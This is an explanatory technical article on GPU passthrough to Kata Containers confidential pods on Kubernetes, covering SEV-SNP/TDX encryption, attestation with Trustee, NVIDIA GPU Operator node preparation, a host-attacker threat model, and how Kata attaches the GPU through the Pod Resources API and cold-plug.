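# GPU passthrough to Kata confidential pods for AI workloads

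## Confidential pods, and what a GPU adds to the problem

GPU passthrough to a Kata confidential pod lets a program on Kubernetes use a whole physical GPU while hiding the program and its data from whoever runs the server. Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system for running software across large groups of machines. Kata Containers is an open-source project that runs each Kubernetes pod in its own small virtual machine. The pod is confidential when the server's processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the host (the physical server with its operating system, hypervisor and administrators) can't read it. Demand comes mostly from AI companies and their customers, who want to run valuable models on sensitive data without trusting the owner of the hardware.

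### Pods, runtimes and Kata

A container is a program packaged with the libraries and files it needs. Kubernetes groups containers that belong together into a pod, where they share a network address and can share storage. A set of central services, the control plane, assigns each pod to a server, which Kubernetes calls a node. An agent on that node, the kubelet, sends requests to containerd, a background service that fetches container images and prepares their filesystems. To start each container, containerd calls a lower-level runtime with a specification of the process and its devices and limits.

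In most clusters the lower-level runtime starts each container as an ordinary process on the host's own kernel, and kernel features fence that process off from its neighbours. In NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers* the shared kernel counts as a potential vulnerability, since a kernel bug can open a way from one container into the whole machine. A pod can opt for a different runtime by naming a runtime class, an entry in the cluster's configuration that containerd matches to one of its installed runtimes. The documentation of Kata Containers has an example for a confidential pod with one GPU on an AMD server, and its essential lines are few:

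```yaml
spec:
  runtimeClassName: kata-qemu-nvidia-gpu-snp
  ...
    resources:
      limits:
        "nvidia.com/pgpu": 1
```

Given that class, containerd calls the Kata runtime, which uses the machine emulator QEMU to launch a virtual machine (the pod VM, or guest) with its own Linux kernel and a small root filesystem. The Kata agent runs inside the guest and creates, starts or stops containers there when the runtime on the host requests it. Little changes for the kubelet, because the pod still starts, stops and reports its status like any other.

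Kata alone protects the host from a hostile container, but the host can still read all of the guest's memory because the hypervisor supplied it. Confidential Containers, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project built on Kata, also protects the guest from the host. Its *Design Overview* compares drawing the protected boundary around a single container, a pod or a whole node. The project's developers chose the pod because a boundary around each container would split the network and storage that a pod's containers share, while a boundary around the node would include the kubelet and other people's pods.

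Confidential pods change some ordinary Kubernetes practices. The guest downloads and unpacks the container image itself, because if containerd fetched it on the host, the host could read or alter it. Administrators can normally open a shell in any running container with `kubectl exec`. NVIDIA's reference architecture for these systems explains that in a confidential pod, the Kata agent checks each request from the host against a fixed policy and can refuse that one.

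### What the processor contributes

Two processor technologies, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, can protect a pod VM. Each turns the VM into a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is isolated by hardware, protects code and data in use, and can prove its own state. Their internals differ considerably, but they give a pod much the same capabilities.

The first protection for a confidential pod's virtual machine is encrypted memory. The memory controller encrypts the guest's private pages with a key that the hardware generates for that virtual machine and never reveals to software. A hypervisor that reads those pages sees ciphertext. Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from overwriting a page or swapping two of them, so SEV-SNP and TDX add access checks. SEV-SNP keeps a table that records which guest owns each page of physical memory and at which guest address, and the processor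 refuses writes by anyone else. In TDX, an Intel-signed software module manages the page tables for private memory and runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot access.

A guest cannot keep all its memory private, because it has to exchange network packets and disk blocks with the outside. Its kernel can therefore mark individual pages as shared, using one bit in its page tables. The host and its devices can read and write shared pages like ordinary memory, so the guest has to encrypt any secrets before putting them there.

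Encrypting memory is of little use if the host has loaded a modified guest into it, so the trusted hardware or the TDX module computes a launch measurement, a SHA-384 hash of the initial contents of the guest's memory, as the hypervisor loads them. For a Kata pod, those contents include the virtual firmware. On SEV-SNP, they can also include hashes of the kernel, the initial filesystem and the kernel's command line. On TDX, the firmware records the kernel in separate measurement registers during boot. The host can still start a modified guest, but that guest will have a different measurement.

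The measurement is useful only if a remote party can verify it. When the guest requests evidence, the platform produces a signed statement containing the measurement, the security firmware versions and a 64-byte field that the guest can fill. The remote party sends the guest a random number to put in that field, which proves that the evidence is fresh. A chain of certificates links the signature to AMD or Intel. The remote party then compares the measurement with the value it expects and decides whether to trust the guest.

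A pod VM needs this exchange because it starts without any secrets. Its memory key lasts only as long as the VM. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* notes that machines in large deployments constantly start and stop, so longer-lived secrets must come from elsewhere. In the Confidential Containers project, they come from Trustee, which combines a verifier with a key broker. According to Red Hat, Trustee checks the evidence against policy and supplies decryption keys or credentials only if the check succeeds.

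### How a GPU reaches memory

A data-centre GPU sits outside the CPU and connects to it over PCI Express (PCIe), the bus that also connects the server's network cards and drives. Software can trigger packets on this bus in two different ways.

The CPU reaches the device through base address registers (BARs). A device has one BAR for each region of registers or memory that it exposes. At start-up, the firmware or operating system determines each region's size and writes the region's starting address into its BAR. After that, an ordinary load or store to an address within the region becomes a PCIe packet to the device. A GPU typically exposes its control registers in one region and a window onto its own memory in another.

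Bulk data moves by direct memory access (DMA), in which the device itself reads and writes system memory while the CPU does other work. To start a computation, the GPU driver writes commands into a buffer in system memory, then signals the GPU by writing to a control register through a BAR. The GPU fetches the commands by DMA, and it can read its input and write its results the same way.

Unrestricted DMA would let any device read any memory in the machine. The IOMMU, a hardware unit between devices and memory, prevents this by translating every address a device uses and blocking any that its tables don't contain. The same translation makes passthrough possible. VFIO, a Linux kernel framework, detaches a GPU from the host's drivers and assigns it to a virtual machine, and the IOMMU's tables then map the GPU's addresses only to that machine's memory. In an ordinary virtual machine, the standard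 NVIDIA driver can run this way at close to full speed.

All of this protects the host and its other tenants from the GPU. It protects a confidential guest much less, because the host's kernel fills the tables.

### Why a GPU is harder than a disk

A confidential pod can use a disk or a network card without trusting it, because the guest encrypts its data first and the device only stores or forwards ciphertext. A GPU has to compute on plaintext, so the data must be exposed on a second chip, outside the memory that SEV-SNP or TDX protects. The data reaches that chip through hardware and software under the host's control, and ordinary PCIe packets are unencrypted. Software on the host could map the GPU's memory window and read the model weights, or present the guest with an emulated device that imitates an NVIDIA GPU and records everything it receives.

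The CPU's protection also interferes with GPU passthrough. SEV-SNP blocks DMA writes to a guest's private pages, and a device that reads them gets ciphertext. TDX also keeps ordinary devices out of private memory. These rules prevent a malicious device from easily bypassing the encryption, but they also apply to the GPU that the pod's owner wants to use. A normal driver, which points the GPU at buffers in the guest's own memory, would fail at its first transfer.

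NVIDIA makes the GPU a TEE in its own right. In confidential computing (CC) mode, the GPU blocks host access to its memory and can produce signed evidence about itself. The guest and GPU agree on encryption keys and exchange data through a staging buffer in shared memory, which holds only encrypted content. NVIDIA calls this a "bounce buffer" in its release notes for Blackwell, the GPU generation after Hopper. Every transfer requires an extra copy and a round of encryption. Evidence from the CPU alone doesn't cover the plaintext in GPU memory, so whoever releases a key needs proof about both chips.

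### Who is untrusted, and what the design is for

Kubernetes normally treats the infrastructure provider as trusted. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* instead treats the provider and any infrastructure software, including the Kubernetes control plane, as potential attackers. The attacker in this threat model may be an administrator with full rights on the host, someone who has taken over the hypervisor, or someone who can submit any instruction to the cluster. The workload owner still has to trust AMD or Intel, NVIDIA, the software inside the guest, and the verifier that releases the secrets.

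NVIDIA does not guarantee availability, since the host can always switch the pod off. It considers most physical attacks out of scope and advises operators to keep the servers in physically secure data centres. Confidential computing also does not protect against threats from within the guest, such as a flaw in the application. The control plane keeps some influence over what goes into the pod. Environment variables and ConfigMaps, the usual Kubernetes means of passing settings to a program, can be manipulated unless they arrive as sealed secrets through Trustee, and a hostile host can tamper with storage mounts. For example, an application that reads the address of its logging server from a ConfigMap could end up sending private data to an attacker, even if the encryption works.

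The main use is running proprietary model weights on someone else's machines. A bank or a hospital may be unwilling to send its data to an outside service, while the company that trained the model is unwilling to hand over the weights. In NVIDIA's proposed arrangement, the model arrives at the customer's site fully encrypted, and the model provider keeps exclusive control of the weights and source code. The customer chooses the inputs, where outputs go and what the system may log. The weights become readable only inside a pod whose state has been verified. In its announcement of OpenShift sandboxed containers 1.13, Red Hat adds that the customer also needs protection from the model's owner, who should never see the customer's data unencrypted.

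Excluding physical attacks is a problem for this use. If the servers are in the customer's own building, the customer, from whom the weights need protecting, has physical access to the hardware. Neither the processor nor the GPU can physically secure the servers against the site's owner, so a provider has to address that risk by contract or by its choice of site.

### From preview to production

GPUs supported confidential computing well before Kubernetes could use it. NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 was the first GPU with the feature, and NVIDIA made single-GPU passthrough to confidential virtual machines generally available in 2024 with CUDA 12.4, a version of its platform for general computing on GPUs. Kubernetes support came through the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's software for installing and managing GPU components on each node. The *Release Notes* for version 23.6.0, from 2023, list confidential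 containers as a new technology preview, which NVIDIA does not support in production.

The preview lasted until version 25.3. *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata*, NVIDIA's guide for that period, describes pods limited to one GPU and local attestation only, with a verifier inside the guest checking the GPU before the containers ran. If the check failed, the containers still started, but CUDA programs stopped with an error. The check could catch a misconfigured GPU, but it gave a remote model owner no evidence on which to release a key.

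Version 25.10 moved the work to early access and added remote attestation through Trustee. According to NVIDIA's *Early Access* documentation, it still supported only SEV-SNP as the CPU technology and a single H100 or H200 per pod. It did not support OpenShift (Red Hat's Kubernetes platform) or upgrades of existing clusters.

General availability followed in May 2026 with version 1.0.0 of NVIDIA's Confidential Containers Reference Architecture, according to the company's *Reference Implementations*. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that version say it added support for TDX and for pods with several GPUs, which work through Protected PCIe on the H100 and H200 and directly on the newer B200. It also supports the RTX Pro 6000, with one GPU per pod. Research and trials are free, but production use requires a paid licence. Kata has to run directly on the physical host because NVIDIA does not support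 running it inside another virtual machine. This rules out an ordinary rented cloud instance as a node.

OpenShift lagged by one release, as version 1.12 of its sandboxed containers offered confidential GPUs only as a technology preview. Red Hat's *Technology Previews* describes this preview as tested on the H100. Version 1.13 made confidential GPUs generally available on bare metal, including several GPUs of a DGX B200 system on one TDX node, and added a preview on Microsoft Azure. A draft of NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.1.0, which is still in preparation, adds the HGX B300 platform, Ubuntu 26.04 as a host system and Kata 3.31.

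### From pod request to CUDA program

On a node that the GPU Operator has prepared, a single-GPU pod with remote attestation starts as follows.

1. A user submits a pod that names a confidential GPU runtime class and requests one GPU.
2. The control plane assigns the pod to a node with a free GPU.
3. The kubelet on that node reserves a GPU through NVIDIA's device plugin.
4. The kubelet asks containerd for the pod, and containerd calls the Kata runtime.
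5. The Kata runtime asks the kubelet which GPU it reserved and finds the matching PCIe device.
6. QEMU launches the pod VM with the GPU attached, and the CPU's TEE measures the initial memory.
7. The guest's kernel boots and starts NVRC, NVIDIA's small init program.
8. NVRC loads the NVIDIA driver, which sets up an encrypted session with the GPU.
9. NVRC lists the GPU's device files and libraries for later use and starts the Kata agent.
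10. The guest sends evidence about CPU and GPU to Trustee and switches the GPU to its ready state.
11. Trustee releases the secrets, and the guest downloads the container image.
12. The Kata agent adds the GPU's device files and libraries to the container and starts it.
13. The program calls CUDA, and the driver and GPU exchange encrypted data through the staging buffer.

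## Preparing a node's GPUs for passthrough

Before a node can run a confidential pod with a GPU, its GPUs must be in a confidential mode, free of any ordinary host driver, and listed as available in the cluster. The GPU Operator prepares them when an administrator sets up the node, usually long before any pod arrives. In Kubernetes, an operator is a program that watches the cluster and installs or changes components until the cluster matches the administrator's configuration. The GPU Operator runs its components as pods on each GPU node. It chooses the components for each node based on the node's labels, which are short key-value pairs in the node's Kubernetes record.

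### Ordinary and confidential nodes

On an ordinary GPU node, the Operator installs the NVIDIA driver on the host. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit then adds the driver's device files and libraries to each container that requests a GPU, and programs in the container call the host's driver. This would defeat the purpose of a confidential pod, because the driver handles the program's data and the host controls the driver. The administrator therefore labels the node for passthrough:

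```
kubectl label node <node-name> nvidia.com/gpu.workload.config=vm-passthrough
```

On a node with this label, the Operator runs the Confidential Computing Manager, the VFIO Manager and the Kata sandbox device plugin instead of the driver and the toolkit. NVIDIA's component lists for the two kinds of node differ in almost every entry.

| | Ordinary GPU node | Node labelled `vm-passthrough` |
|---|---|---|
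| NVIDIA driver | On the host | Only inside the guest |
| What a container's program uses | The host's driver, through files the toolkit adds | A whole GPU attached to the pod VM |
| Resource name in Kubernetes | `nvidia.com/gpu` | `nvidia.com/pgpu` |
| GPU metrics on the host | Yes, through NVIDIA's DCGM | No |
| Splitting one GPU among pods | Yes, through the MIG Manager | No |

Only Node Feature Discovery runs on both kinds of node. It detects the processor's security features and the GPU hardware and records them as labels. According to NVIDIA's *Running KubeVirt VMs with the GPU Operator*, the Operator also starts a small validator on passthrough nodes to check the other components.

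An administrator who wants only confidential nodes can make `vm-passthrough` the default for the whole cluster. In either case, the Operator's sandbox mode has to be `kata`, because the Operator otherwise prepares nodes for KubeVirt, which runs conventional virtual machines on Kubernetes. In version 26.3.0, NVIDIA deprecated the Operator's Kata Manager, which used to install Kata. A separate package, kata-deploy, now installs the runtime, the guest images and the runtime classes.

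The choice applies to the whole node. According to NVIDIA's *Deploy Confidential Containers*, a labelled node cannot run traditional GPU containers. Red Hat (2026) describes the same restriction on OpenShift, where all NVIDIA GPUs on a node belong to one runtime class until an administrator reconfigures them. The hardware doesn't require this restriction. In version 26.7.0 of the Operator, NVIDIA added a way to allocate GPUs that lets ordinary containers share a node with KubeVirt virtual machines. However, a known flaw allows the scheduler to assign the same physical GPU to a container and a virtual machine, and whichever starts second fails. Giving each node a fixed role avoids that conflict, but GPUs may sit idle while pods of the other kind wait.

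### Setting the mode, binding and advertising

The Confidential Computing Manager (CC Manager) sets the mode of every GPU on the node, by default to `on`. In `on` mode, the GPU encrypts its bus traffic, enables its other security features and turns off its performance counters, which could reveal something about a computation. In `off` mode, it works like any other GPU. NVIDIA also lists a `devtools` mode, which keeps the security features but allows profiling and debugging. The deployment guide leaves out `devtools` and adds `ppcie`, for Hopper systems that give eight GPUs to one pod VM.

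An administrator can also set the GPU mode by hand. Hailu's *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* gives the commands for servers with Hopper GPUs. A user with root rights on the host runs a Python script from NVIDIA, which sets the mode of each GPU in turn and resets it. CC mode and PPCIe mode are mutually exclusive, so the script has to turn one off before it can turn on the other. The GPU keeps its setting through reboots and power cycles.

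The VFIO Manager loads vfio-pci, the kernel driver that VFIO uses for PCIe devices, and binds it to the node's GPUs and to its NVSwitches, which connect the GPUs in a large server to each other. Linux lets only one driver control a device at a time. The vfio-pci driver holds the GPU without operating it and gives QEMU access to it, so that the NVIDIA driver in the guest can operate it later.

In Hailu's manual procedure for AMD servers, the administrator looks up the PCI IDs of the hardware, such as `10de:2335` for an H200 and `10de:22a3` for an NVSwitch. The administrator adds them to the kernel's boot parameters, reboots, and then registers them with vfio-pci. The command `lspci -nnk -d 10de:` should then show vfio-pci as the driver in use for each device.

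A driver left over from earlier use can prevent the binding, so NVIDIA requires administrators to remove any NVIDIA driver from the host first. Its example configuration also blocks nouveau, an open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs that comes with Linux. Cozystack's *GPU Passthrough Fails on a Host with a Pre-installed NVIDIA Driver* explains how to fix the problem on a cloud platform that uses the GPU Operator. After the administrator restarts the VFIO Manager, it should bind the GPUs within a couple of minutes. The administrator also has to manually clear a label that still marks the driver as pre-installed.

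The Kata sandbox device plugin discovers the GPUs that are ready for passthrough and reports them to the kubelet as the resource `nvidia.com/pgpu`. The kubelet publishes their number in the node's record. When a pod requests GPUs, the control plane's scheduler, which assigns pods to nodes, looks for a node with enough available. The plugin also writes the host's CDI file, which the Kata runtime later uses to find the right PCIe device.

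A GPU that isn't bound to vfio-pci doesn't count towards `nvidia.com/pgpu`. If a node's total is zero, a pod that needs this resource stays Pending with the message "Insufficient nvidia.com/pgpu". NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* gives three other common causes of the same message: the node lacks the passthrough label, one of the Operator's components isn't running, or other pods already hold all the GPUs.

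The single name `nvidia.com/pgpu` works well if all GPUs in the cluster are the same model. In a mixed cluster, a pod that needs the memory of an H100 could get a GPU with less. Administrators can prevent this by setting the plugin's `P_GPU_ALIAS` variable to an empty value. The plugin then advertises each model under its own name, for example `nvidia.com/GH100_H100L_94GB`. These names replace `nvidia.com/pgpu`, so both new and existing pod definitions have to request them. The `NVSWITCH_ALIAS` variable does the same for NVSwitches.

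### Changing the mode of a node

An administrator can set a default mode for the cluster in the Operator's configuration, or set the mode for one node with the label `nvidia.com/cc.mode`, which overrides the default.

1. The administrator removes all user workloads from the node.
2. The administrator sets `nvidia.com/cc.mode` to `on`, `off` or `ppcie`.
3. The CC Manager evicts the Operator's other components from the node.
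4. The manager unbinds the GPUs from vfio-pci.
5. The manager changes the mode and resets the GPUs.
6. The other components return, and the VFIO Manager and the device plugin make the GPUs available again.

The manager evicts only the Operator's own components. A user's pod stays on the node, and the change may fail if that pod still holds a GPU. The unbinding step comes from the deployment guide, but NVIDIA's newer *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* omits it. The change takes one to two minutes, and the manager reports the result in two further labels.

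| Label | Set by | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `nvidia.com/cc.mode` | Administrator | `on`, `off`, `ppcie` | The mode the node should have |
| `nvidia.com/cc.mode.state` | CC Manager | `on`, `off`, `ppcie`, `failed` | The last mode applied successfully, or an error |
| `nvidia.com/cc.ready.state` | CC Manager | `true`, `false` | Whether the node can run confidential pods |

The change is complete when `cc.mode` and `cc.mode.state` match. If they differ, the change is usually still in progress. A `cc.mode.state` value of `failed` means the last attempt ended in an error. NVIDIA advises administrators to look first for user pods still running on the node, then to read the manager's log and check the virtualization settings in the BIOS. Applying the `cc.mode` label again starts another attempt.

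The third label, `cc.ready.state`, is `true` when the applied mode is `on` or `ppcie` and `false` when it is `off`. NVIDIA doesn't define its value after a failure, so an administrator should check `cc.mode.state` as well. The label also doesn't show whether a GPU is in its own ready state, which a GPU in CC mode needs before it accepts work. According to NVIDIA, an attestation agent inside the guest sets that state after the pod VM has started. A node can therefore have the label `cc.ready.state=true` while none of its GPUs is in the ready state.

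Administrators can set `ppcie` only on individual nodes, not as a cluster-wide default. NVIDIA doesn't give a reason for this rule, but the mode's hardware requirements may explain it. NVIDIA (2025) limits the mode to air-cooled Hopper servers that pass all eight GPUs and four NVSwitches to one virtual machine, so setting `ppcie` on a node commits the whole server to one confidential pod at a time. A cluster-wide default would also apply to Blackwell nodes, which don't support the mode, and to Hopper nodes intended for single-GPU pods.

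### Hardware, firmware and software requirements

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists AMD's Milan and Genoa processors for SEV-SNP, and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids for TDX. The host has to run Ubuntu 25.10 with Linux kernel 6.17 or later. For confidential virtual machines without Kubernetes, NVIDIA asked for older kernels in August 2025 (6.11 on AMD and a modified 6.12 on Intel). On OpenShift, Red Hat doesn't allow mixing SEV-SNP and TDX in a cluster.

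The administrator has to enable several features in the server's BIOS before installing any of this software. For Intel servers, Hailu lists memory encryption, its multi-key extension, TDX, and SGX, an older Intel technology that TDX uses for remote attestation. For AMD servers, the list includes memory encryption, SEV-SNP, and the table that records which guest owns each page.

GPU passthrough needs hardware virtualization, the IOMMU and a PCIe feature called Access Control Services (ACS). Without ACS, two devices behind the same PCIe switch may be able to exchange packets directly, without going through the IOMMU. Linux then has to treat them as one group and can't safely assign them to different virtual machines. An administrator can check that the IOMMU is active by looking for numbered entries in the directory `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups`.

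Older versions of the GPU's firmware, the VBIOS, don't support every confidential mode. For its August 2025 driver release, NVIDIA gives the minimum version as 96.00.D9.00 for the H100 and H200, 97.00.C5.00 for the B200 and 98.02.81.00.01 for the RTX Pro 6000. Servers with several Hopper GPUs receive the VBIOS as part of a larger firmware package. With version 1.6.0 of that package, a GPU in PPCIe mode could disappear from the PCIe bus during boot. Version 1.7.0 fixed this. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out downgrading the package from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier.

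Version 1.0.0 of the reference architecture requires Kubernetes 1.32 or later and containerd 2.2.2, and containerd is the only container service NVIDIA supports. The draft notes for version 1.1.0 add containerd 2.3. The node must be a physical server. In *Prerequisites*, NVIDIA also asks administrators to turn on two optional kubelet features. `KubeletPodResourcesGet` lets the Kata runtime look up which GPU a pod has received, and Kubernetes enables it by default from version 1.34. `RuntimeClassInImageCriApi` lets confidential and ordinary pods on one node use different methods of preparing container images, and it is off by default.

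The kubelet may also time out when starting a pod if the guest takes too long to download a large AI image. For large images, NVIDIA recommends raising the kubelet's request timeout to 20 minutes, which matches the limit in Kata's configuration for NVIDIA GPUs.

Every GPU on the host has to be in a confidential mode, since NVIDIA doesn't support converting only some of them. A pod also has to take whole GPUs, so a small model occupies an entire H100 even if it would fit in a fraction of one. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* rules out both MIG, which splits a GPU in hardware, and vGPU, which shares one between virtual machines.

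NVIDIA's documents conflict on how many pods can share such a server. In its list of supported platforms, NVIDIA requires all GPUs to go to one pod VM, even for single-GPU passthrough. Taken literally, this would bar single-GPU pods from an eight-GPU server. In the architecture overview, NVIDIA applies the requirement only to pods with several GPUs. The August 2025 release also added support for several confidential VMs on one node, each with its own GPU. The overview is more plausible, and Hailu also describes CC mode as assigning each GPU separately.

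### What a hostile host can gain

All of these components run on the untrusted host, so a dishonest administrator can replace the CC Manager with a modified version, edit any label or run the mode script directly. This is acceptable because the preparation only makes a GPU available. The workload's owner releases secrets based on signed evidence from the hardware, which the host can't produce by editing the cluster's records.

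Labels are unsigned text in the Kubernetes database, and anyone with permission to edit a node can change them. An honest operator can use them to keep confidential pods off nodes where attestation would fail. Labels can also be wrong by accident, like the leftover driver label that Cozystack describes. Setting `cc.mode.state` to `on` by hand doesn't change the GPU's actual mode. The false label may lead the scheduler to place a pod on the node, but attestation doesn't use it.

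If an administrator leaves a GPU in `off` mode and labels the node as ready, the pod VM can still start with the GPU attached, but the guest fails to collect evidence from the GPU. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists making sure that CC mode is on as the first remedy for a failed report or certificate request. Under Trustee's default policy, as Red Hat describes it, both the CPU and the GPU have to pass before the pod receives a secret. The model therefore stays encrypted, and an attacker who leaves CC mode off only stops the pod from working, which the host could also do by switching off the server.

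NVIDIA's acceptance tests for new installations include the case of a GPU outside CC mode. The system must fail closed, withholding the secrets, if the GPU is not in CC mode, the guest image has been modified, or the pod was started with the wrong runtime class.

The protection depends on the owner's policy for releasing secrets. If the policy checked only the CPU, Trustee would release the model key to a guest with an unprotected GPU. Data that reaches the pod by another route also needs protection, such as a hospital's patient records sent over the network by a client that never sees the attestation result. Red Hat gives network authentication keys as an example of what Trustee can release. If the pod can get its network key only from Trustee, a pod that fails attestation can't prove to the client that it is the genuine service.

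The `devtools` mode is harder to notice from inside the pod. In the `on` mode, the driver accepts no work until software in the guest puts the GPU into the ready state. A GPU in `devtools` mode starts in the ready state, which NVIDIA lists as a known issue. A CUDA program can therefore run before anyone has checked the GPU, and a correct result from a simple calculation doesn't prove that the GPU is in its production mode. However, the GPU's evidence shows that it is in `devtools` mode, so attestation fails. This protects a model whose key comes from Trustee, but a model stored unencrypted in the container image would still run on a GPU that permits debugging.

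The device plugin could also report false information, such as a wrong model name or more GPUs than the server has. Pods might then fail to start or land on an unsuitable GPU, but the verifier checks the GPU's signed identity, not the resource name. The host also gains little by changing the mode after attestation, because the change requires a reset. The reset ends the encrypted session between the guest and the GPU, so the running program loses its GPU.

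## Attaching the GPU when the pod's virtual machine starts

On a prepared node, the GPUs are available as `nvidia.com/pgpu`, but none is attached to a virtual machine yet. QEMU attaches a GPU to a pod VM when it launches the VM with that GPU on its command line. Kubernetes gives the runtime a container's device list only when it creates the container, and by then the pod VM is already running. Kata therefore has to find out earlier, and by another route, which GPU the pod will use.

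The Kata Containers documentation illustrates this process with a GPU whose device ID on the host is `vfio0` and whose PCI address is `0000:21:00.0`.

### Reserving a GPU

A pod's manifest specifies only how many GPUs it needs, such as `nvidia.com/pgpu: 1`. The scheduler picks a node, and the kubelet there picks a free GPU, here `vfio0`, from the device IDs listed by NVIDIA's sandbox device plugin. The kubelet then calls the plugin to allocate it. The plugin returns a `DeviceSpec`, which contains the path of the GPU's device file on the host, and the kubelet records that `vfio0` belongs to this container.

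According to Kubernetes' *Device Plugins*, a container can request such devices only in whole numbers, and two containers can't share one. A pod with two containers that each run a CUDA program therefore needs two GPUs, unless its author puts both programs in one container.

Kubernetes also lets a plugin suggest which free devices to allocate together, for example because they are close to each other in the server. NVIDIA's *sandbox-device-plugin* does not do this yet, but it is on the project's to-do list. The missing feature does not affect pods that use one GPU or every GPU in the server. The list also includes a better health check, as the current one is basic. The host has no NVIDIA driver that could test the GPU more thoroughly, so some faults may appear only when the driver starts inside the guest.

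### The host's CDI file

A container usually needs more than a device file to use a GPU, such as libraries, environment variables or commands that run at start-up. The Container Device Interface (CDI) is a standard file format for listing all of these under one device name. The name consists of a vendor, a class and a device, as in `nvidia.com/pgpu=vfio0`.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) gives two standard directories for CDI files, `/etc/cdi` and `/var/run/cdi`. When a runtime receives a CDI name, it searches these directories for the matching entry and applies the entry's `containerEdits` to the container's specification. Device plugins had to pass CDI names through workarounds such as annotations until the Kubernetes enhancement proposal *KEP-4009* added a dedicated field for them.

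On a node for confidential pods, the sandbox device plugin writes the file `/var/run/cdi/nvidia.yaml`. For a single GPU, its essential lines would look roughly like this:

```yaml
kind: nvidia.com/pgpu
devices:
- name: vfio0
  containerEdits:
    deviceNodes:
    - path: /dev/vfio/devices/vfio0
```

The host's CDI entry points only to the VFIO file that QEMU uses to take control of the GPU. It contains no CUDA libraries because the host has no NVIDIA driver for them to work with. The guest's own CDI file for the same GPU, with the class `nvidia.com/gpu`, lists the driver's device files and libraries.

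### Finding the GPU before the container exists

The kubelet controls containerd through the Container Runtime Interface (CRI). It first sends a `RunPodSandbox` request for the pod's shared environment, then a `CreateContainer` request for each container. With an ordinary runtime, the sandbox is mostly a shared network, and device files aren't needed until the containers start, but with Kata the sandbox is the pod's virtual machine.

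Kubernetes' *KEP-4112* describes the resulting gap. The kubelet has already reserved the GPU when it sends the sandbox request, but the request contains no device information, so the runtime receives that information one container at a time.

Kata gets the missing information from the kubelet's Pod Resources API, a local service that monitoring programs also use. While it creates the sandbox, the runtime calls its own function `coldPlugDevices()`, which sends the pod's name and namespace to the API. For a pod named `cuda-vectoradd-kata`, the useful part of the response would be:

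```yaml
name: cuda-vectoradd-kata
containers:
- name: cuda-vectoradd
  devices:
  - resource_name: nvidia.com/pgpu
    device_ids: ["vfio0"]
```

Kubernetes' *KEP-3695* added the `Get` call that makes this query possible. The API's older `List` call returns the devices of every pod on the node. Both calls are read-only and use a root-owned socket, `/var/lib/kubelet/pod-resources/kubelet.sock`. The kubelet responds from records in memory, and the proposal's target is a response within 100 milliseconds for 99% of calls, so the query should add little to a pod's start-up time.

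The `Get` call depends on the kubelet feature `KubeletPodResourcesGet`, which administrators have to turn on themselves in Kubernetes 1.32 and 1.33. The proposal's authors, who use the GitHub names moshe010 and guptaNswati, list it as stable from version 1.36. NVIDIA places the setting in the kubelet's configuration file, usually `/var/lib/kubelet/config.yaml`:

```yaml
featureGates:
  KubeletPodResourcesGet: true
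```

If the feature is off, the kubelet returns an error for every `Get` call, so Kata can't identify the GPU to attach. This is the main reason Red Hat requires OpenShift 4.21.9 or later for NVIDIA GPUs in sandboxed containers.

KEP-4112 proposes that the kubelet include the devices of all the pod's containers in the sandbox request, so Kata would not need a separate query. The runtime could also compare this list with the devices in each later `CreateContainer` request and reject a container if they differ.

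### From a device ID to a QEMU command

The runtime now has the resource name and the device ID, but QEMU needs a PCI address. The runtime uses the name and ID to find that address in four steps.

1. It joins the two parts of the response into the CDI name `nvidia.com/pgpu=vfio0`.
2. It passes the name to the function `config.InjectCDIDevices()`, which adds the device to the container specification.
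3. It consults the host's CDI file and finds the path `/dev/vfio/devices/vfio0`.
4. It looks up the PCI address behind that path, `0000:21:00.0`, and launches QEMU.

In Kata's example, a single `-device vfio-pci` option in the QEMU command attaches the GPU. It has five settings, in this order:

| Setting | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `host` | `0000:21:00.0` | The GPU's physical address: PCI domain 0000, bus 21, device 00, function 0 |
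| `x-pci-vendor-id` | `0x10de` | The manufacturer that the guest sees, here NVIDIA |
| `x-pci-device-id` | `0x2321` | The model that the guest sees, here an H100 with 94 GB of memory |
| `bus` | `rp0` | The virtual PCIe port to which QEMU connects the GPU |
| `iommufd` | A generated name | The QEMU object that sets up the GPU's access to memory |

`rp0` is a root port, which on a physical server connects the processor to a PCIe device or to a switch with several devices behind it. QEMU creates a virtual root port, so the guest finds the GPU during boot as it would on a physical machine.

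Kata's runtime can give the guest a flattened device layout or reproduce the host's arrangement of switches and ports, according to Superuser's report of a talk by NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser at the OpenInfra Summit Europe 2025. Reproducing the host's arrangement helps drivers that check whether two devices are close enough for fast direct transfers. A flat layout has no disadvantage for a pod with one GPU and no other physical device.

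### Cold-plug and hot-plug

QEMU attaches the GPU before the guest boots (cold-plug) rather than while it is running (hot-plug). Kata's configuration for NVIDIA GPUs sets `cold_plug_vfio` to `root-port` and `hot_plug_vfio` to `no-port`. NVIDIA's stack supports only cold-plug, even for Kata pods without memory encryption.

Hot-plug would fit the CRI's order of requests better. Kata could start the virtual machine without a GPU and attach one when the `CreateContainer` request arrives with the device list, so it would not need the Pod Resources API. But QEMU can't add root ports to a running virtual machine. According to KEP-4112, the runtime would have to determine in advance how many ports to create, and attachment would fail if the containers needed more devices than there were free ports. Each port would also need an address range large enough for a GPU's memory window, which can span many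 gigabytes. Inside the guest, the kernel would have to detect the new GPU and start its driver, and NVRC would have to update the guest's CDI file.

In a confidential VM, hot-plug would also complicate attestation. A guest that pulls its image from a private registry can request the registry password from Trustee as soon as it boots. With hot-plug, the GPU would not be attached yet, so the guest could send evidence only about the CPU. The workload's owner would have to release the password without evidence about the GPU, then require a second attestation before releasing the model key. With cold-plug, the first attestation can cover both the CPU and the GPU.

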